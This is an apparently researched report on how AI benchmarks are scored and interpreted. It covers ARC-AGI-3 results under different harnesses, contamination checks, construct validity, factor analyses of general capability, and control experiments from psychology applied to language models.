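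The scoring rule has changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that in March the baseline was the second-best of ten players, and that a system got no credit for beating it. In the current version of ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), dated 20 April, the baseline is the upper-median player, for instance the third-best of five who finished, and a system can earn some credit for being up to 1.15 times as efficient as that player. The report's text puts the maximum score for a level at 115%, but the printed formula squares 1.15, which gives 132%. The changes don't affect the 25% example, but they make very high scores slightly easier to reach.

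Neither version penalizes computation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which studies what limits systems on the benchmark, notes that only moves in the game count against a system. A model may reason for an hour before pressing a key. ARC Prize chose moves because they allow a direct comparison with people, but systems with equal scores can use very different amounts of computing, so the cost of a run should be reported next to its score.

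### The scores from March to December 2026

| When | System | Standard harness | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Four leading models | Under 1% | |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the public games only |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
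| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

At launch in March, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%, while the April report ranked Anthropic's Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Later in the spring, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% in a run that cost around $10,000. Scores have risen enormously since then, but several of the comparisons people drew from the rise were wrong.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that 7.8% was too low a score for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two features of its API, the service through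 which other companies' software uses its models. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Neither gives the model any hints about the games. Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The jump from 7.8% to 38.3% overstates the effect, because the two scores come from different games. The 7.8% is for the 55 "semi-private" games that ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard, and the 38.3% is for 25 games that anyone can play online. On those public games the official harness gave Sol 13.3%, so OpenAI's title is right that the settings roughly tripled its score. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. If so, Sol with its memory intact was not far behind an ordinary person, which would be hard to guess from the official 7.8%.

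The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison isn't valid because the two models were tested with different harnesses and on different games.

The same mistake spread much further in September. Greg Brockman closed Astra's launch with "Welcome to the AGI era", and many reports of the launch compared Astra's score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra was run with OpenAI's memory features, in what ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, and Sol was run without them. TNW admitted that its coverage had made this comparison without a warning. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

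The full list of Astra runs from ARC Prize is more informative than any single score. Models like Astra can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. With the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% from medium effort upwards, and TNW reports that it was 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. The 99.9% is the best of several runs. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the gap between 98.4% and 99.9% could be luck. The draft announcement that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the adapter run at maximum effort, but the published version gave 99.99%.

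The best adapter run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the standard run at maximum effort, because a model that remembers its plans needs fewer moves and fewer calls. Both were far above the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's published policy. This matters when comparing the scores with those of any model that had to stay within the limit, though it does not make the scores wrong.

A popular statistic is that Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) specifies that this figure comes from a run with OpenAI's adapter and covers only the levels Astra completed. Comparing it with the 62.7% would therefore be wrong.

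ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, using the adapter, and that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness. Which company is ahead therefore depends on whether the models were run with the adapter or the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon looks mediocre with one and nearly perfect with the other, a gap of almost 48 points.

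Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part of a separate competition for open-source systems that run without internet access, scoring 72.56%. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, because the competition uses a different set of 55 games, which ARC Prize guards more closely, and its entrants built their systems for this benchmark. The runner-up finished 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

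### Did the official harness change?

If ARC Prize had improved its harness between July and September, comparing 62.7% with 7.8% would also be unfair. Three published descriptions fit the same basic design, which suggests that it did not, at least in what matters most, which is what the model can carry from one turn to the next. In April, the standard instructions told the model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. In July, OpenAI described a harness that kept moves and brief notes but discarded private reasoning. In September, ARC Prize said its standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep.

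ARC Prize changed its policy on harnesses. In the April report, it planned to publish official scores without any harness, by which it meant special outside help. It now has a named "standard harness" and reports results with a provider's adapter separately.

Matching descriptions do not prove that the code is identical, and a small change, such as a longer record of past moves, could raise scores. ARC Prize's testing code is public, so anyone can compare the July and September versions. Rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol on the September version would be a better test. Still, a harness change is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because standard scores were already climbing fast before Astra arrived. Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by the end of July.

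### Which number counts

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that its human testers play without preparation, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to do the same. If engineers first build special tools for the system, the score partly measures the engineers' work. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment that supports this. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another, the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize also released a program that gets 100% on all the public games just by replaying human moves.

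OpenAI replies that deleting a model's reasoning after each move is an odd way to test how well it learns. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept, and customers use them that way. The comparison with people arguably supports OpenAI's argument, since human testers could remember their plan from one key press to the next.

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Chollet responded in July that testers may not use a harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. But he accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer, as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost. OpenAI's two features meet that description.

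The right figure depends on the claim. The 99.9% figure is the relevant one for the claim that Astra can learn unfamiliar puzzle games when used as its developer recommends. For comparing companies, the result from the standard harness is better because every model is tested the same way. But that harness deletes models' private reasoning, which puts those that rely heavily on it at a disadvantage. Both figures are useful to someone choosing a model for real work.

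TNW's headline overstates the harness's role by crediting it, and not the model, with the 99.9%. With much the same memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%. The games were different, so the 60-point gap can't be used to measure the model's contribution, but most of the gap has to come from the model.

### Secret questions and the Witness test

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants in the training data, is harder to detect than a change of harness. In its crudest form, the model memorises the answers. Keeping them secret prevents this, but a developer can still train on published practice material. OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public puzzles of the first ARC-AGI benchmark, scored 75.7% on it in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* discloses this training, which is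 legitimate. But the result then shows what a model can do after practice, which is a weaker claim than saying it can handle something new.

Keeping test puzzles secret gives less protection against training on lookalikes. A developer can have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the ones that worked. If the model trains on millions of these, few secret puzzles will be unfamiliar to it. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. Its main evidence is a reasoning log from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzle as a grid of numbers but called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC Prize uses those colours, but the prompt neither gave them nor named the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, though it doesn't show that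 any secret puzzle had leaked.

ARC-AGI-3 has 110 secret games and 25 public ones, but the 55 semi-private games used for the leaderboard pass through the model developers' computers during a test. The developers agree not to keep them, though ARC Prize acknowledges that some may leak. To detect leaks, it monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores, but it has given contradictory accounts of what that gap should be. In April it described the private games as much harder than the public ones, while in a later policy it described the semi-private games as easier than the public ones. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the April description. Until ARC Prize resolves the contradiction, outsiders can't infer much from the gap.

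A better check is a similar test that developers have had no reason to train for, such as Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a statistical tie with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Kimi K3. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Opus 5 clearly led Anthropic's Fable models, with 30.2% against around 20%. Opus 5 also improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

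Results on individual puzzles are more suggestive than the totals. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of this type. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on such games, but Witness cannot show whether it did.

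Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, answered that one bad game may be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while losing badly overall. Ning then clarified that Opus 5 had also made broader gains on Witness, though far smaller ones. Each man was defending his own benchmark, but they agreed on a lot. Opus 5 is better at unfamiliar puzzle games than the model before it, and the rise on ARC-AGI-3 probably exaggerates the improvement. One private test can't support more than that, because outsiders can't check Witness's questions, which are kept secret so that models aren't trained on them.

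### An operating system for $916

In May 2026 Google claimed that AI agents had built an operating system for $916. No leaderboard with a standard harness exists for this task, so the main things to check are the cost and the amount of human help. The claim is striking because the price is so low. If that price covered only the run that worked, and nine others at the same price had failed first, the total cost would be $9,160. A month of an engineer's time spent writing instructions or repairing the harness would add more than another $9,160.

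"Operating system" also needs a definition. It could mean a program that starts a computer and runs one demonstration, or a rival to Linux that people could rely on every day. Students write the simpler kind for university courses, and a lot of their code is public, so a model's training data probably includes many finished examples. An agent that cheaply assembles a familiar kind of program is useful, but designing a new kind is a different achievement.

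To check the claim, an outsider would need the code, the instructions people wrote, and the logs of every run, including the failures. They could then start the system on an ordinary machine, try things the demonstration left out, and search the code for long passages that match public projects. They could also ask the same agents for an unusual variant that nobody has published, and add up the total cost. Without the logs, a reader can conclude at most that Google had one successful run at that price.

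## Whether a test measures the ability it names

A laboratory can run a test carefully, report every detail and still draw the wrong conclusion from the score. The score records performance, meaning what the system did on those questions, but most claims about AI concern competence, the underlying ability the test is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence about that ability.

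Construct validity comes from psychology, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. Psychologists can't measure openness to experience directly, as they can measure height with a tape measure. They infer it from answers to many questions, and then have to show that the answers reflect the trait and not, say, tiredness or confusing wording.

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of grade-school maths problems. A problem of this kind might be: "A baker makes 48 rolls, sells half in the morning and a quarter of the rest in the afternoon. How many are left?" A program marks the answer correct if the final number is 18. GSM8K's creators say that it is useful for studying the "informal reasoning ability" of language models, which is a bigger claim than saying that it tests arithmetic.

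Psychologists divide construct validity into several parts. Face validity is whether the test looks right at first glance, and GSM8K does, since its problems are obviously maths problems. Content validity is whether the questions cover all the important aspects of the ability. GSM8K covers school arithmetic well, but it covers mathematics badly because it has no proofs. Predictive validity is whether the score predicts performance on other tasks. If a firm picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its GSM8K score, someone should check whether models with higher scores make fewer mistakes on tax forms.

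A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability. A model that is above average on GSM8K, for example, should also be above average on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A test has discriminant validity if its scores agree less with those from tests of other abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that if maths scores correlated as strongly with history trivia scores as with each other, they would be evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks, but not of a separate mathematical ability.

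### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how often benchmark builders check any of this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search left 2,189, and a small OpenAI model then removed clearly irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They then answered 21 questions about each paper, covering how it defined the ability, where the tasks came from, how it scored the answers and what it concluded.

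About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

Only 16.0% used statistical tests or gave uncertainty estimates when comparing results. If a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, so another model that scores 83% may be no better.

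These percentages describe what papers reported. A benchmark can be a good test even if its creators never argued that it was, and some of the evidence offered for others may be weak. The reviewers also agreed only moderately. On 46 papers that two people read, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the decimals in the percentages are unreliable. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside the conferences, and everything since 2024. It is good evidence that weak validation was common in academic benchmarks, but it can't show whether a particular newer benchmark is sound.

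### Eight questions to ask about a benchmark

Bean and colleagues give eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks, and apply them to GSM8K. Readers can use them as questions.

| Question | Answer for GSM8K |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the ability, and what does the test leave out? | The scope is clear. The creators say the problems need both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but they don't measure the two separately |
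| Could a system fail for an unrelated reason? | Yes, a slip in arithmetic can spoil good reasoning. The creators gave their own model a calculator, but other testers may not |
| Are the questions a fair sample? | Mostly. The writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results, but there are no reworded versions |
| Do the questions come from an older test, with its faults? | No, they were new |
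| Could the answers be in the training data? | Probably, since models do much worse on new questions of the same kind |
| Is the difference between two scores bigger than chance? | The creators ran their models several times and reported the spread |
| What do the wrong answers have in common? | The creators did not check, though later researchers did |
| Why does the score matter outside the test? | The creators explain how GSM8K improves on earlier maths problems, but not how school maths relates to reasoning in general |

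Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but that claiming the result shows "logical reasoning" requires more argument.

An outsider can examine the wrong answers without statistics if the developer publishes them. A model might solve the baker's problem correctly but be marked wrong for writing "eighteen" where the marking program expected "18". If many of its errors are like this, the low score mostly reflects formatting. If the model keeps taking a quarter of 48 instead of a quarter of 24, the score reflects errors in reasoning.

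### Estimating abilities from many scores

Since every benchmark has faults, researchers also try to estimate abilities from many benchmarks at once. The standard method is factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error. A score on a sarcasm test might be 0.8 times a language ability, plus 0.1 times a memory ability, plus an error due to odd wording. The general equation is x = Lf + e, where x is the list of a model's scores, f its hidden abilities, L the weights and e the errors. Researchers observe only the scores, so they use a program to search for the weights that best reproduce the correlations between scores.

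Kearns argues that this method, which psychologists developed for people, misleads when applied to AI, because larger models do better at almost everything. Kearns took the scores of 4,395 publicly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from spotting sarcasm to tracking objects as they change places. Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, responsible for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and it rose with the number of weights in the model. What looks like general ability may therefore partly be size. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, has three steps:

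1. Adjust each score for guessing. On a yes-or-no task, a model that knows nothing still gets about 50%. If B is the score and c the guessing rate, the adjusted score is log[(B − c)/(1 − B)], apart from some rescaling. A score of 75% becomes log 1, or 0, because it is halfway between guessing and perfection. A score of 95% becomes log 9, or about 2.2.
2. Let size influence the abilities. Each hidden ability depends on the logarithm of the number of weights, so doubling a model's size always adds the same amount.
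3. Let the abilities influence the adjusted scores, with a separate error for each task, so that a badly worded task doesn't distort the estimate of the ability.

The result was three main abilities instead of one. Kearns describes the first as simple counting and parsing, which improves earliest as models grow. The second includes sarcasm and judgements about causes. The third is keeping track of things over many steps, which appears mostly in the largest models.

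Kearns tested the model's predictions by hiding one task at a time, estimating the abilities from the other 18, and using the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to predict the highest 20%. The model's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 3.561 for a scaling law, a formula that predicts scores from size alone. The error was 1.473 for "observational scaling laws", which compress the known scores into a few components but don't account for errors in individual tests.

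Kearns's model has a large advantage over size alone, and the advantage holds for all 19 tasks. Its advantage over observational scaling laws is doubtful, because it did better on only 12 of the 19 tasks, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the gap in the averages comes from a single task about the order of events. So a model's scores on other tasks predict its performance on a new task much better than its size does, but it is unclear which way of combining those scores is best.

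The thesis's own results count against Kearns's further conclusion that the dominant factor is an illusion caused by size. Repeating the analysis with the adjusted scores but without size produced almost the same three abilities, so the adjustment seems to have broken up the dominant factor. And when Kearns subtracted the effect of size from the original scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of what the tasks have in common but leaves a good deal unexplained.

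### Checking scores against a theory

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) starts from theory instead of data. A nomological network, part of Cronbach and Meehl's original proposal, maps how an ability should relate to particular tasks and to other abilities. Later psychologists preferred other approaches. Denny Borsboom held that a test is valid only if a real attribute causes its scores, which is very hard to establish for a language model. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane asked whether each conclusion drawn from a score is justified. Freiesleben thinks this approach gives too little help in deciding what "reasoning" means.

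To test reasoning, in Freiesleben's example, a researcher first writes down what the theory predicts, for instance that reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. The researcher then uses a benchmark for each narrow task that reasoning involves, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, combines the results into a reasoning score, and checks whether its correlations with the other abilities match the predictions. If they don't, either the tests or the theory must change, and the researcher can't tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because AI benchmarks are still immature. That is reasonable now, but a researcher who always blamed the tests could never learn that the theory was wrong.

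The network in this example comes from research on human abilities, and Kearns warns against applying such theories to AI. Freiesleben accepts that a network for language models may be quite different, but wants to start with the human one because readers interpret "reasoning" as they would for a person. This is a good argument when the aim is to judge a public claim. If a model reasons well on tests but has a very poor working memory, people who hear that it "can reason" will expect it to do things it can't.

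Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a similar check in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and paired each with an AI benchmark that should need the same ability. Scores on a picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing pattern in a grid, correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from ARC Prize. They correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 general benchmarks. A test with convergent and discriminant validity should show this pattern. But the 0.87 comes from six models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1. The other two pairs had correlations of 0.43 and 0.24, neither statistically significant.

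### The general factor

Defenders of benchmarks have a good reply to these criticisms. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which we would not expect if each benchmark measured only its own quirks. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

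In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people, that those who did well on one test tended to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. A single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Krakauer looked for such a factor in AI models, as did Haznitrama and colleagues in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and Epoch AI in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looked for one in models' scores on safety tests.

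| Study | What it covered | Variance that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90%, or 77% after removing the trend over time |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Frontier models | 79.4% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 models, 8 safety benchmarks | 47%, with a poor fit |

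The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Together they are still strong evidence against the view that benchmark results never carry over to anything else. A model that is far ahead on many tests will probably do well on another similar test. Epoch AI relies on this when it combines 41 benchmarks into a single index of general capability.

The safety tests are an exception, because three factors fit their results much better than one. How strictly models refuse requests was almost unrelated (0.01) to the factor that includes TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. A company therefore can't show that its model is "safer" in general by showing that it refuses more requests.

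A strong general factor also makes it harder to justify naming benchmarks after particular abilities. If maths scores track coding scores almost as closely as they track other maths scores, there is little evidence that a maths benchmark measures mathematical ability specifically. After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that two maths benchmarks correlated with tests in other subjects: GSM8K with HumanEval, a coding benchmark (0.53), and MATH with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (0.59). GSM8K may therefore measure how reliably a model carries out steps more than the reasoning that competition maths needs, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

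Krakauer also found negative correlations between the two groups and concluded that models gain one ability at the expense of another. That conclusion is weak because removing a factor on which five benchmarks have nearly equal weight forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

The correlation between benchmark scores could have either of two causes, according to Epoch AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but forecasts should differ. In the deep world, progress on tested tasks would carry over to tasks that nobody has trained for, while in the contingent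 world developers would have to work on each improvement separately.

Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker factor. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced maths. The top five are all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. A better test would check whether scores still follow the general factor on an unusual benchmark that nobody has trained for.

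Factor analysis also misses any weakness that all models share. A factor summarises differences between models, so taking 30 points off every model's score on one benchmark would not change any correlation. If every model scored zero on some task, that task would drop out of the analysis. Models can therefore share a general factor and still have large gaps that any person would notice, so the factor can't show that they have general intelligence in the human sense.

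A single number that summarises a model's ability can show which model is ahead without showing how far ahead it is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4, and that the size of each step on an index like Epoch AI's depends on the assumptions of the statistical model behind it.

An invented example shows how much a strong general factor can hide:

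| Model | Maths | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Third | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| New model A | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| New model B | 70 | 90 | 80 |

Across the five models, the correlation between maths and coding is 0.90, and one factor explains 95% of the variance. But nearly all of that variance comes from the difference between old and new models. A and B have the same average, but B scores 20 points higher on coding, so a buyer who needs a model for programming should choose B.

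## Control experiments that separate right answers from the ability behind them

A model can do better on a test than its competence warrants, and its scores can't show how it reached its answers. A student who has memorised the answers and one who understands the subject may both get full marks, and we can tell them apart only by asking further questions.

Test performance can also be worse than the underlying ability. The psychologist Jean Piaget saw that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and argued that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Many later researchers think that younger babies do know this, but forget about the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to reach it. Language models can have the same problem. In 2024 Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that several small models gave sentences probabilities that distinguished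 good grammar from bad, yet did badly when asked outright whether a sentence was grammatical. Critics who cite a failed test therefore need to rule out other explanations as much as enthusiasts who cite a success.

### Mitchell's six principles as a procedure

Psychologists who study babies and animals have dealt with both errors for over a century. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell drew six principles from their work in a talk in December 2025. She wrote up the talk in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* and also published the principles in AI Magazine in 2026. They work well as a procedure. Suppose a hospital's model sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine, and agrees with experienced nurses 90% of the time.

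1. Distrust the first impression. If the model adds "I'm worried about this patient", it will seem to understand medicine, which is the ELIZA effect again.
2. Think of another way to get the same answers, and run a control that rules it out. Urgent messages may simply be longer, so test the model on urgent and routine messages of equal length.
3. Change details that shouldn't matter, such as names, spelling or the order of the options. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* mentions a study of 11 language models in which reordering the answers to multiple-choice questions could change the scores.
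4. Find out how the model gets its answers. Ask it to state its rule, then check whether that rule predicts what it does with other messages.
5. If the model fails, look for an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability. Perhaps some messages arrive as photographs that it can't read.
6. Study the errors, and publish disappointing results. If most of the mistakes are short messages about chest pain, length is probably part of the explanation.

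Mitchell says that the second step is perhaps the most important and that AI researchers largely ignore it. It is also the hardest, because someone has to think of the rival explanation first.

### Clever Hans and the climbing circle

Clever Hans was a German horse who became famous in 1904 for doing arithmetic, telling the time and naming composers by tapping a hoof. Observers first suspected that the trainer was signalling the answers. But Hans could still perform when the trainer was away, and an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tested whether Hans was instead reading the face of whoever asked the question.

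| Condition | If Hans can calculate | If Hans reads faces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer absent | Right answers | Right answers | Right answers |
| Questioner doesn't know the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers |
| Hans can't see the questioner's face | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers |

Removing the trainer ruled out one kind of fraud. Both explanations in the table predict the same result without the trainer, so only the other two conditions could distinguish them. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that people's faces changed slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps, and that Hans stopped when he saw the change. Pfungst couldn't stop giving these signals himself, even when he tried.

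A more recent case took longer to work out, and the outcome was less clear. In 2007 researchers showed babies a puppet show in which a wooden circle with googly eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed the circle to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the babies then reached for the helpful triangle. The researchers ran controls for simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement, and concluded that babies as young as six months prefer those who help others.

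In 2012 a second group, led by Damian Scarf, noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top in the helping scene but didn't bounce in the hindering scene. They restaged the play with bouncing in the helping scene, the hindering scene or both. The babies tended to choose the puppet from the scene with bouncing, and split about evenly when both scenes had it. Kiley Hamlin, first author on the 2007 study, replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that Scarf's puppets may not have seemed to be trying to get anywhere, in which case the babies had no helping to recognise. In 2024 a repeat of the original study by 37 laboratories, with many more babies, found no significant preference for the helper.

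That result counts against the 2007 claim, but it doesn't prove that Scarf was right about the bouncing. If there was no reliable preference, there was nothing for either theory to explain. The original researchers were careful, but they still missed a detail in their controls that someone else spotted five years later. An AI company that runs a single set of controls before a launch could easily miss one too.

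### Altered alphabets and a transparent bag

Two disputes about language models in 2023 followed the same pattern, though newer models have since changed the results. The first was about analogies. If "abc" changes to "abd", how should "pqrs" change? Most people answer "pqrt". In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 beat or nearly matched people on four sets of analogy problems, including letter puzzles like this one.

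A model could solve such puzzles because it has seen the alphabet many times. Martha Lewis and Mitchell therefore gave solvers an invented alphabet, with some letters reordered or with symbols such as % and & replacing letters. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also test counting, since the solver has to find positions in an unfamiliar list. They found that GPT-4 matched people when it could write and run code. So the models may have failed partly because they had trouble with counting rather than with analogy, the kind of obstacle the fifth step is meant to find.

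The second dispute concerned theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In a well-known test, which LCFI's *cognitive psychology for ai evaluation* uses as an example, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", so Sam, who hasn't looked inside, should expect chocolate. The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in early 2023 that the latest GPT-3 model solved 93% of such tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, but the model still predicted that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate.

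Kosinski added controls to the version published in 2024. Each of the 40 tasks had eight variants, including some in which the label was correct or the character had looked inside, and a model had to get all eight right to pass. The GPT-3 model that had scored 93% fell to 20%. GPT-4 scored 75%, similar to six-year-olds. Ullman's critique was therefore right about the model it addressed, but within a few months it no longer applied to the best model available.

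### Right answers with the wrong rule

Mitchell's group applied the fourth step to ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the style of the first ARC-AGI benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people, and each is built around one of 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2026) asked three models from 2025 for the rule as well as the finished grid, then sorted the rules into three groups: intended, unintended (fitting the examples but missing the concept) and wrong.

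In one puzzle, the correct rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 produced that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a different one, which was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted every example, but the colours had numbers only because the researchers had written the grids as digits for the models, such as 1 for blue and 2 for red.

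| Model (with Python) | Correct grids, from digits | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule, from digits | Correct grids, from images | Intended rules, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% of the grids right, slightly fewer than o3 did from digits. Mitchell writes in her essay that when the grids were correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. The 90% seems to leave out answers the researchers couldn't classify, often because the person had written nothing clear. These made up 19% of people's correct grids. About 7% came with an unintended or wrong rule, which leaves 74% with a clearly intended one, and 74 out of 81 is 91%. If all the unclassifiable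 answers were based on unintended rules, people would have used the intended rule about as often as the models did.

That is unlikely, and the wording of the rules is further evidence of a difference. People wrote more often about objects and shapes, and the models about cells, rows and values. But people had never seen the digits, so they couldn't have taken Gemini's shortcut. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the digit version.

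On the image version, however, accuracy understates the models' ability. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, largely because they misread the images, for instance by miscounting the rows. Gemini produced the correct grid for only 5.8% of the puzzles but found the intended rule in almost a quarter of them. Strict format requirements can also hide ability. Without Python, Claude's score on the digit version rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids with extra brackets or commas.

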